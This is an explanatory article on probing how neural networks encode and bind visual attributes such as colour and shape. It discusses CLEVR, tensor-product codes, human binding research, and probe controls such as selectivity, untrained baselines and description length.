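# Probing how neural networks represent and combine colour, shape and other visual attributes

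## What would count as a compositional representation of colour and shape?

A neural network that processes images turns each picture into long lists of numbers, then relies on those numbers for tasks such as naming an object or matching the picture to a caption. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to find out what the numbers represent. Colour, shape, size and material are convenient test cases because anyone can check the right answer and because they combine freely, so a cube or a sphere can be either red or blue. Roughly, a representation is compositional if its pattern for a red cube consists of a pattern for red and a pattern for cube, and if the same pattern for red appears when the object is a sphere. This definition is incomplete because a network can have such patterns for red, blue, cube and sphere and still lose track of which colour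 went with which shape.

An attribute is a dimension such as colour, a value is one setting of it, such as red, and an object is a combination of values, one for each attribute. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a model produces for an image, a text or a part of either. Binding means recording which values belong to the same object.

### CLEVR

Much of the evidence comes from pictures of simple solids on a plain background. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 such scenes and about a million questions about them. Every object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder. It is small or large, shiny metal or matte rubber, and grey, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow. This gives 24 combinations of colour and shape, and 96 combinations of all four attributes.

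A program randomly generates a scene description with three to ten objects and their positions. The 3D software Blender then renders the scene, with small random shifts of the camera and lights. The program prevents objects from overlapping and keeps each one at least partly visible. The labels come directly from the description, so they are exact and need no manual annotation.

For probing, the random draw matters more than the exact labels. In photographs, colour and shape are correlated. Bananas are mostly yellow, so a classifier that detects bananas will look like a fairly good detector of yellow. In CLEVR, shape doesn't predict colour, so a classifier that detects only shape will name the colour correctly one time in eight. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether their questions gave away the answers, by training a network on the text alone. Its accuracy was close to chance, which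 is 12.5% for colour, 33.3% for shape and 50% for size and material. Full control also lets an experimenter render two scenes that differ only in how the attribute values are paired, or remove every purple cube from the training pictures while keeping other purple objects and other cubes.

The drawback of CLEVR is that its scenes are simple. Johnson and colleagues themselves warned that a hand-built system with knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on it and fail elsewhere. Likewise, a clear result on rendered solids may not carry over to real scenes such as a street or a kitchen.

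### The models

Most recent probing work concerns CLIP, DINOv2 and vision-language models. These models usually contain a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small squares and represents each square with a vector called a patch token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, where they exchange information. Many vision transformers also have a summary token, an extra vector that comes to represent the whole picture.

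CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single embedding. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's embedding has a higher cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) with the embedding of its own caption than with those of other pictures' captions. To classify a picture, a user writes several candidate captions and picks the one with the highest similarity. All the information used to match a picture with a caption must therefore fit into one vector for the picture and one for the caption, which is a large part of why CLIP comes up so often in discussions of binding.

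DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on images without captions. One copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy when the two receive different crops of the same image, or when some square patches of the image are hidden from the first copy. If DINOv2's embeddings represent colour and shape separately, the network learned to do this without words such as "red" and "cube".

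Vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, both of which have openly available weights, take a picture and a question and produce text. An image encoder produces patch tokens, a small network converts them into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes the picture and question as one sequence. Because no single vector has to hold the whole scene, this design has more room to keep objects apart than CLIP's single image embedding.

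A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict a known property of the input, such as an object's colour. If it succeeds on new pictures, the activations carry information about that property, given suitable controls for how much the probe's own learning contributed to its success.

### Encoded, reusable, bound

"Does the model represent colour?" runs several questions together, and people who disagree about the answer have often just picked different ones.

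An embedding encodes an attribute, such as colour, if some probe can recover that attribute from it at better than chance. This condition is weak, since the raw pixels of the picture already meet it.

One criterion is that the attribute must be a reusable part, so the pattern for red must stay the same across objects. The change in the embedding from a red cube to a blue cube should match the change from a red sphere to a blue sphere, so that a colour probe trained on spheres also works on cubes.

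Testing whether an embedding binds an attribute value to its object requires a scene with at least two objects, because a lone red cube has no other object to confuse it with. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the information a representation contains about which objects are present or absent, out of all possible objects. For CLEVR, ignoring position and repeated objects, this means 96 yes-or-no answers per scene, one for each combination of colour, shape, size and material, such as whether the scene contains a small red metal cube.

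A yes to one of these questions does not carry over to the next, as a very small example shows.

### Sums and products

In a simple example with two colours and two shapes, each value has one coordinate, in the order red, blue, cube, sphere. An object's embedding has a 1 in the coordinate of each value the object has, and 0 elsewhere. A scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings.

| | red | blue | cube | sphere |
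|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue sphere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **scene 1: red cube, blue sphere** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| blue cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **scene 2: blue cube, red sphere** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The two scenes get the same vector, even though each object on its own had a faultless embedding, with colour and shape in separate, reusable coordinates. A probe can still detect from the sum that the scene contains something red and something cubic, but no probe can recover which colour goes with which shape, because a probe must give identical outputs for identical inputs. A representation like this, which records the values in a scene but not how they pair up, is a bag of concepts.

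Multiplying before adding solves the problem. Suppose red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), and likewise cube is (1, 0) and sphere is (0, 1). Multiplying every colour coordinate by every shape coordinate gives four products for each object, and each of the four is then summed across objects.

| | red × cube | red × sphere | blue × cube | blue × sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scene 1: red cube, blue sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
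| scene 2: blue cube, red sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Now the scenes differ in every coordinate. The bag of concepts can still be recovered, since adding the two "red" entries gives the number of red objects. This works only if the multiplication comes before the addition. Adding the colours first gives (1, 1), adding the shapes gives (1, 1), and multiplying those sums gives four 1s for both scenes. A flexible probe that multiplies coordinates of an already summed embedding has the same problem, so the model itself must compute the products for each object before adding the objects together.

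The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is the table of all pairwise products of their entries. If object $k$ has colour vector $c_k$ and shape vector $s_k$, the additive scene embedding is $\sum_k (c_k + s_k)$ and the product version is $\sum_k c_k \otimes s_k$. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed the second form as a general way for networks to store structured data, with a "role" vector for each slot and a "filler" vector for whatever occupies it. Here, shape is the role and colour is the filler. Smolensky illustrates the confusion with letters. If a network codes letters by position and adds up the pairs *ab* and *cd*, it gets the same result as for *ad* and *cb*. Using each first letter's right-hand neighbour as its role removes the confusion.

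Smolensky also showed how to recover a filler. To find the colour of the cube, take the dot product of each row of the table with the cube vector (1, 0). Scene 1 gives (1, 0), red, and scene 2 gives (0, 1), blue. These answers are exact because the cube and sphere vectors are at right angles. If the sphere vector were instead (0.6, 0.8), it would overlap with the cube vector, and the same operation on scene 1 would return red plus 0.6 of blue. This partly assigns the sphere's colour to the cube, which is the mistake binding is supposed to prevent. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a corrected query removes the error. Here that query is (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the cube vector and 0 with the sphere vector. So overlap between patterns does not destroy the pairing in a product code, but a probe or a later layer needs the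 right query to recover the colour without interference.

Sums of two-way products can fail to distinguish scenes when objects have more than two attributes. Suppose one scene contains a small red cube, a large red sphere, a large blue cube and a small blue sphere, and another contains the same objects with all four sizes swapped. Both scenes contain each pairing of colour with shape, colour with size and shape with size exactly once, so their sums of two-way products are identical. A three-way product, which Smolensky obtains by applying the same operation twice, distinguishes the scenes.

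### Conjunctive codes

A cruder way to keep the scenes apart is to give every combination its own pattern, with no shared parts. In such a conjunctive code, the patterns for "red cube" and "red sphere" have no more in common than those for "red cube" and "blue sphere". The code needs no separate mechanism for binding, because each pattern already specifies which colour goes with which shape. But the number of patterns grows quickly. CLEVR's 15 attribute values make 96 possible objects, which is manageable, but ten attributes with ten values each would need ten billion patterns, compared with 100 if each value had its own pattern. The code also doesn't help with new combinations. A network that uses it and has seen purple spheres and red cubes has learned nothing it can apply to a purple cube.

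The four numbers in the product table above could equally well be a conjunctive code with one coordinate per pair. Smolensky notes that when every value has its own single coordinate, every binding does too. The two kinds of code differ when the values' vectors overlap. In a product code, the similarity of two products is the product of the similarities, $(c \otimes s)\cdot(c' \otimes s') = (c \cdot c')(s \cdot s')$. If red is (1, 0) and orange is (0.8, 0.6), a red cube and an orange cube have similarity 0.8, and the product rule gives a pattern for an orange cube even if no training picture contained one. In a strictly conjunctive code, the similarity is zero and there is no such rule. Whether a code is compositional therefore depends on how its patterns vary over many combinations, and can't be determined from the pattern for a single scene.

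Similarities can also distinguish an additive code from a conjunctive one. In the additive example, a red cube and a red sphere have a cosine similarity of 0.5, since they share one of two values, and a red cube and a blue sphere have 0. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for this intermediate level in Qwen2.5-VL. They showed the model one coloured shape at a time, in random positions, and computed the similarity between its embeddings for every pair of colour–shape combinations. The matrix of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the ideal matrix for shared parts and at 0.63 with the ideal matrix for a conjunctive code. Even a purely additive model would correlate with the conjunctive matrix, because both ideal matrices give each combination its highest similarity with itself. The result favours shared parts for single objects,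 but because each picture contained only one object, it cannot show whether the model keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape when there are two.

### The binding problem in human vision

The term "binding" comes from psychology and neuroscience. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that human vision registers colour, orientation and other dimensions separately and in parallel across the whole visual field, and that focused attention then joins the features at one location into an object. They used "dimension" for what we call an attribute and "feature" for what we call a value. They wrote of "conjunctions" of features, and the problem of how features are joined became known as "the binding problem".

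In one of their experiments, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, with up to 30 letters on a card, so they had to use both colour and shape to identify the target. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate Treisman and Gelade put at about 60 milliseconds per item. When the target was anything blue or any S, one feature was enough, and each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target. The theory also predicts that features will recombine wrongly when attention is overloaded, an effect Treisman and Schmidt reported in 1982. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* describes how people who briefly see blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A, which is the same kind of error as confusing scene 1 with scene 2. They make this error more often than they report a colour or letter that was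 never there. Brain damage can make such errors happen regularly. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* describes a patient known as R.M., who had lost most of his sense of where things were and might report a yellow triangle when the display held a yellow square and a blue triangle.

Researchers disagree about whether the brain has a binding problem to solve. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the problem may be an artefact of assuming that separate brain areas handle separate features. They point out that visual neurons respond to several features at once, and that deep neural networks process images well without separating features and rejoining them. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies that people demonstrably bind features incorrectly. In one display, red and green dots drift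 in opposite directions, and the pairing of colour and direction at the edges is the reverse of that in the centre. Viewers who look near the centre can see the dots at the edges with the centre's pairing. Arnold also doubts that studying artificial networks reveals much about human vision.

Whatever is true of brains, the argument from artificial networks is weaker than it looks. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* cites several studies in which vision and vision-language models become noticeably worse at matching features to objects when scenes are cluttered or objects share features. Scholte and de Haan are discussing natural scenes, where features occur together in predictable ways that a network can rely on. CLEVR scenes lack that predictability. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on a task similar to Treisman and Gelade's search task. They found that the model's attention,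 meaning the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. They attribute the model's errors to the shared features themselves. If they are right, reusing the same values across objects causes interference between the objects that share them, in networks as in people.

### The swapped palettes

Before such probes were common, researchers mostly tested for compositional representations through a model's behaviour, by withholding some combinations of attributes and checking whether the model could handle them. Johnson and colleagues included an early and influential test of this kind in the CLEVR paper, now usually called CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test), which uses two new versions of the dataset. In Condition A, every cube is yellow, brown, blue or grey, and every cylinder is cyan, purple, green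 or red. Condition B swaps the two palettes. Spheres come in all eight colours in both conditions, and so serve as a control. The training and test combinations are therefore disjoint only for cubes and cylinders, although *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, describes them as disjoint without this exception.

They then trained several question-answering systems on Condition A and tested them on both conditions. The strongest combined an image network, a recurrent network that processed the question, and an attention step that selected regions of the picture. It named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres was about the same in both, so the colours had not become harder. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only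 from 90% to 81%. These systems date from 2016, so the scores are not evidence about current models, but the test is still worth understanding for what one can and cannot conclude from it.

Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn representations that properly disentangle the attributes of objects. That is fair for the system as a whole, but it does not show that the image network's embeddings mixed up colour and shape, because the error could arise at a later stage. Even if the embeddings had separate coordinates for every colour and shape, the part of the system that turns them into an answer would still have learned from Condition A, where no cube is purple and using shape as evidence about colour improves accuracy. Say a purple object in poor light scores 2 for purple and 1 for blue, and training has added a penalty of 3 to purple whenever the object is a cube. In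 Condition A the penalty can only help. In Condition B a purple cube in the same light scores −1 for purple and 1 for blue, so the system answers "blue".

The experiment's design makes this plausible. The image network had learned from ordinary photographs, and Johnson and colleagues kept its weights frozen, so training on Condition A could not have changed how it represented a purple cube. Any bias learned from the palettes was in the parts they did train: the question reader, the attention step and the final classifier. The result for material suggests that attention still selected the right object most of the time, so the final classifier is the most likely source of the bias. But the frozen embeddings may have mixed colour and shape from the start, representing purple differently in a cube and in a cylinder, in which case no classifier trained only on Condition A could have done much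 better. Either problem would produce a fall like the one from 85% to 51%.

Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the embeddings directly. A researcher could train a colour probe on frozen embeddings of spheres alone and then test it on cubes. Spheres occur in all eight colours, so the probe could not learn the shortcut of predicting colour from shape. If it succeeded on cubes, the embeddings contained colour in a reusable form that the later stages had failed to use. A probe trained on all of Condition A would be much less informative, since it could learn the same shortcut as the system it was meant to diagnose.

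## Can a probe read a single attribute, and is the answer the model's or the probe's?

Training a probe like the sphere-only colour probe above involves several choices, some of which change what the result means. Suppose a researcher is studying an open-weight vision-language model with pictures that each show one coloured solid. The researcher runs every picture through the model and saves one layer's activations as a table, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, typically a few thousand columns. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the probe is trained. Many researchers repeat this for every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

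A probe usually takes one vector as input, so the researcher must pick a row of the table or combine several. The researcher can use the summary token (if the model has one), the patch tokens that cover the object, or the last token of the prompt, from which a vision-language model produces the first word of its answer. The simplest option is mean pooling, which averages all the rows.

Mean pooling, which averages an image encoder's patch tokens, discards most information about where things were. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered traffic scenes that differed in a single respect, such as which of a truck's two blinkers was on. They trained linear probes on every layer of six small vision-language models and rescaled accuracy linearly so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On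 the average of the image encoder's patch tokens, the blinker probe scored close to 0. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both vectors, it reached about 0.85 on Ovis2.5 and 0.73 on Qwen3-VL for trucks five metres away, although the models' activations were the same. A probe that fails on an average therefore shows only that the average lacks the information in a form the probe can use. Colour is less vulnerable, since a red object should shift the average in much the same way wherever it stands.

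Rescaling each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training pictures helps before fitting the probe. According to *Cosine Misleads* (2026), skipping this step makes a probe's accuracy depend more on the scale of the activations than on how readable the information is. The rescaling can't make inseparable classes separable, as Theodoridis and colleagues point out, because a linear probe could absorb it into its weights.

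A linear probe turns the vector $h$ into one score per colour, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each of CLEVR's eight colours. The score for red is the dot product of $h$ with the red row, plus red's entry in $b$. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives eight positive probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct colour.

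A two-layer probe adds an intermediate step:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

Here $g$ replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of coordinates that no weighted sum can capture. A two-layer probe is also much bigger. With 4,096 coordinates and eight colours, a linear probe has 32,776 adjustable numbers, while a two-layer probe with 512 intermediate units has about 2.1 million.

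The researcher fits the probe on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on another. Near-copies of a picture must all go into the same part, or the probe can score well by matching test pictures to ones it was fitted on. The researcher also needs a baseline to compare the accuracy with. Chance, which is 12.5% for colour in CLEVR, is the obvious choice but a weak one.

### Two studies on CLEVR

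In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit for extracting activations from open-weight vision-language models, and tried it on CLEVR. They sorted questions into six groups by type of answer: colour, material, shape, size, number, or yes/no. They gave the model a picture and a question, then averaged its activations over all input tokens at the middle layer and at the last layer. They trained a two-layer probe with 512 intermediate units to predict the correct answer from these activations, using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled answers.

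Colour was the easiest attribute to read. The colour probe did significantly better than its control on all eight models and at both layers. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect in many of the groups, especially at the last layer. The probe on LLaVA-1.5 did only slightly better than its control, although most of the differences were statistically significant. Sheta and colleagues took the small margin as a sign of weaker competence.

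The other study, *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026), used linear probes to measure how much information a model's internal state contains beyond what the question requires. The researchers used 2,400 CLEVR pictures, 300 for each number of objects from three to ten. For every object, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a gray rubber cube in the image?" and told it to reply in one word. The description always contained the shape, plus as few other words as it took to single out the object. They also made noisy and blurred copies of the pictures, and kept everything derived from one picture in the same part of the data. The probes read the hidden state (the activation vector at a given layer) from which the model produced its one-word reply. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the separate values)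 at the best layer.

| | colour | shape | material | size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| LLaVA-7B (version 1.6) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Colour and material look equally readable here, but a colour probe chooses among eight options and a material probe between two. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0, Qwen3-VL scores 0.83 for colour, 0.78 for size and 0.68 for material, so colour is again the most readable of the three. The perfect scores for shape have a less interesting explanation, discussed below.

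The probes could also read information that the question didn't ask about, nearly all of it irrelevant to a yes-or-no answer about one object. For each colour, shape, material and size, they predicted whether any other object in the scene had it. Accuracy on Qwen3-VL's hidden states ranged from 0.65 to 0.87, depending on the attribute, compared with 0.50 for chance. The probe's estimate of the number of other objects was off by 0.6 on average, compared with 2.0 for the baseline. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the accuracy for background attributes as near the ceiling, which is generous, since some of the figures for the other two models are as low as 0.56 and 0.57.

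Some information about the object's colour even reaches the output. A model's logits are the scores it gives to each possible next token. In Qwen3-VL, the top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", revealed almost nothing about the object's colour (0.14), but the top 30 to 40 (0.84) revealed almost as much as the best hidden state. These results don't establish that the model uses the object's colour to produce its reply; that would take an intervention.

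### Results by depth

A single accuracy figure for a whole model can mislead because probe accuracy varies so much between layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning*, trained linear probes for CLEVR attributes such as shape and colour on Qwen3-VL's key–value cache, the vectors that each layer stores for its attention step. Accuracy averaged 64.36% over all layers but was 98.2% to 98.9% in the deeper ones. The researchers also trained a small network to translate the cache into the format of a text-only language model. After translation, average accuracy fell to 49.16%, and accuracy in the deeper layers fell to 80.6%. The translation evidently lost much of the visual information or left it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

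In the traffic scenes of Theodoridis and colleagues, a probe for whether a pedestrian was present started at chance in the earliest layers of the image encoder. By the middle to late layers it was nearly perfect for pedestrians up to 20 metres away. The blinker probe on averaged patch tokens scored near 0 throughout the image encoder, then jumped from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 within one or two middle layers of the language model. In those layers the probe also received the vector of the last prompt token, and the prompt asked which blinker was on. The language model probably computed the answer there from the spatial arrangement of the patches, which is the explanation the researchers favour. If so, the late jump comes from the language model answering the prompt, unlike the early rise for pedestrians, which comes from the image encoder's representation of the scene.

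Linear probes can read categories from both photographs and rendered scenes. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on averaged image tokens from the language-model part of LLaVA-NeXT to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the embeddings of self-supervised image encoders. But category, colour and shape are correlated in photographs, so this result doesn't show which of them the probes relied on.

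### A probe can learn the task itself

The raw pixels of a picture determine the colour of every object in it, so a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples could learn to name colours from the pixels alone. It could also learn to do this from any activations that preserve the picture, even if the model has done nothing useful with colour. High accuracy may therefore be due to the model, the probe or both.

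In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe rather than the model. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. These labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

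A linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A two-layer probe with 1,000 intermediate units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The bigger probe's 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech is no evidence of extra grammatical information in ELMo, because it was also 21.6 points better at memorising random labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut the intermediate units to 10, accuracy on parts of speech was still 97.2%, and selectivity rose to 16.6. Using fewer training examples or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not raise it reliably. They concluded that probes with a few hundred intermediate units are generally larger than they need to be. The probe in VLM-Lens, with 512 units, is in this range.

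VLM-Lens does have a control, which shuffles the labels. Sheta and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for it, but it tests something different from a true control task. In a true control task for pictures of single objects, each of CLEVR's 96 kinds of object would get a random colour name. Every small red metal cube might be "green" and every large red metal cube "purple". A probe that memorised these 96 labels would also do well on new pictures. Shuffling gives each example its own random label, so two pictures of small red metal cubes can have different ones. Nothing the probe memorises then helps with new pictures, and even a huge probe will score at about chance on them. The VLM-Lens control can therefore show whether a probe benefits from some answers being more common than others, but not whether the probe is too powerful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability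 research, also misses this distinction when it defines a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

Selectivity also has a weakness, because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, accuracy should have stayed the same.

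For colour and shape, this dependence can be misleading. A strictly conjunctive code has one coordinate for each of the 96 objects, so a linear probe can attach any label to any object. It will be perfect at both the control task and naming colours, and its selectivity will be zero. In an additive code, the objects share 15 coordinates, and a linear probe cannot fit 96 arbitrary labels, so its selectivity will be high. Since colour is perfectly readable in both codes, low selectivity for a linear probe may reflect how the model stores objects and need not mean that the probe is too expressive.

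Another solution is to avoid training a probe. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) takes the vector of one token at some layer and passes it through the model's remaining layers, while blocking attention to all other tokens. The model's output layer then ranks the words in its vocabulary. A colour counts as recovered if its name is among the top ten for at least one image token on the object. Over five visual tasks, including colour and shape in CLEVR, iLens succeeded 54.66% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over layers, compared with 25.12% for Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts the vector into a different prompt. On average, the right word first appeared about 31% of the way through the layers with iLens and 56% with Patchscopes.

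iLens can't have memorised CLEVR's labels, because no part of it was trained on them. But allowing ten guesses is lenient when there are only eight colours, since a token that brought up every colour word would count as a success. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a trained probe might still read a colour from a vector that the model's later layers don't turn into a word.

### Random networks already separate colours

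Even when a small, highly selective probe reads colour with near-perfect accuracy, the model's training may have had nothing to do with it. A uniformly coloured patch can be described by three numbers, its red, green and blue intensities $r$, $g$ and $b$. The first layer of a vision transformer multiplies pixel values by weights and adds them up, so the patch's vector is $r\,u + g\,v + b\,w$ plus a constant, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ depend only on the weights. In an untrained network, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are random vectors with hundreds of coordinates or more, so they are almost certainly linearly independent, in which case a linear probe can recover $r$, $g$ and $b$ exactly. Later layers distort this information but don't necessarily remove it.

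Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured the effect in two older image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, with seven values of each attribute in the training set. When the networks had random weights, linear probes on the upper layers of both read all three attributes at better than chance (14.3%). Colour was the most readable, then shape, then texture. The colour probe was perfect on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and on ResNet-50. In a second set of pictures, which showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, probes on the same layer of untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, when chance was 4.3%.

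Training a network to classify shape made shape easier for a probe to read and made colour and texture harder, although accuracy for both stayed above chance. When colour and shape predicted the correct label equally well during training, probes could still read colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to read from some layers of AlexNet than before training. The networks favoured whichever attribute had been easier to read before training, when their weights were random.

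So the untrained baseline, the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights, matters most for colour. Colour was the easiest attribute in VLM-Lens, but this is weak evidence about what those models learned, because the same ranking appears in untrained networks. Neither VLM-Lens nor the Apple study compares its CLEVR results with an untrained model. The omission is less serious than it would be with single objects, because a random network cannot pick out the object that a question refers to. It would still be useful to know how well a probe on a random network can identify which colours a scene contains.

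A simple baseline is to retrain the probes on a randomly initialised model. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave language models drawing code and trained probes to predict how many rectangles and trapeziums the code would draw. They used the baseline to rule out shortcuts based on surface statistics of the input. The retrained probes did much worse, so the original probes had relied on something the models learned in training. Probes did about equally well on models with and without vision-language training, so that training was not what helped.

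Probes on a trained and an untrained network may reach similar accuracy in different ways. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. They inferred that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

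### Accuracy ignores effort

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two embeddings even though it needs 50 examples to learn colour from one and 50,000 from the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) captures this difference by measuring how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the embeddings. The message is shorter when the labels are easier to predict from the embeddings.

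In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of $t_1$ labels, gets no help from a probe, so with $C$ possible values each label costs $\log_2 C$ bits. Sender and recipient then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the current probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero if the probe was confident and right. If the blocks end at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

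$$L = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1}, \ldots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1}, \ldots, x_{t_{i+1}})$$

where $x$ stands for the embeddings and $y$ for the labels. Here is an invented example with 1,000 colour labels and two embeddings, A and B.

| labels | bits per label, A | bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
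| 401 to 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **total bits** | **530** | **970** |

Without a probe, the message would take 3,000 bits. The two probes are equally good by the last block, so comparing their final accuracy would show no difference between the embeddings. But the message for B is nearly twice as long because its probe took longer to learn.

Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, which includes the probe itself in the code length. The sender transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, and weights take more bits the further they depart from what sender and receiver expected in advance. A large probe with finely tuned weights therefore produces a long code even if it makes no mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Blier and Ollivier's finding that the online method gives much tighter estimates. *Adversarial Scrubbing of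 Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes code length as the effort needed to reach a certain accuracy, whether through a more complex probe or more data.

The Apple study includes a rough equivalent of description length. Fedzechkina and colleagues varied the number of training examples on two CLEVR tasks and found that probes on the logits beat chance with as few as 100 examples and began to level off at around 5,000. A full description length would reduce such a curve to one number, which could be compared between colour and material, or between models. The untrained baseline would still be needed, since a probe may also learn colour quickly from a random network.

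### The question can supply the answer

A vision-language model's hidden states mix text and image information, so a probe on them may read the prompt instead of the picture. This explains the perfect shape scores in the Apple study. Every question named the object's shape, and the probes for object attributes used only questions whose correct answer was yes, so a probe could get the shape right every time by detecting whether the prompt contained "cube", "sphere" or "cylinder". Fedzechkina and colleagues leave shape out when they compare attributes mentioned in the prompt with unmentioned ones, but they still report the 1.00 for shape in their results.

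This objection also partly applies to the other three attributes, because many questions included a word for colour, material or size. The 15,600 descriptions contain 17,328 adjectives, or about 1.1 each, for the three attributes. A probe that read every adjective and otherwise guessed at random could average at most about 0.67 over colour, material and size. The probes actually averaged 0.86 for Qwen3-VL, 0.82 for LLaVA and 0.80 for Llama-3.2, so they must have got much of their information from the picture. The researchers' comparison of mentioned and unmentioned attributes for the logits supports this conclusion. Probes read the mentioned attributes more accurately, but also read the unmentioned ones well.

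Researchers have had this concern since they began probing such models. In *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022) designed data sets to limit what a model could guess from the text. They found that the models of the time handled colour by combining picture and text, but seemed to rely more on biases in the text for position and size.

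Text can also change how a model represents the picture. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), prompts that emphasised shape made the image tokens point more strongly along the direction for the object's shape, with little change along the direction for its colour. Prompts that emphasised colour did the reverse. In most vision-language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a researcher can avoid this effect by placing the picture before the question and probing only the image tokens. A probe on the last token, or on an average over the whole input, can still be affected by the question.

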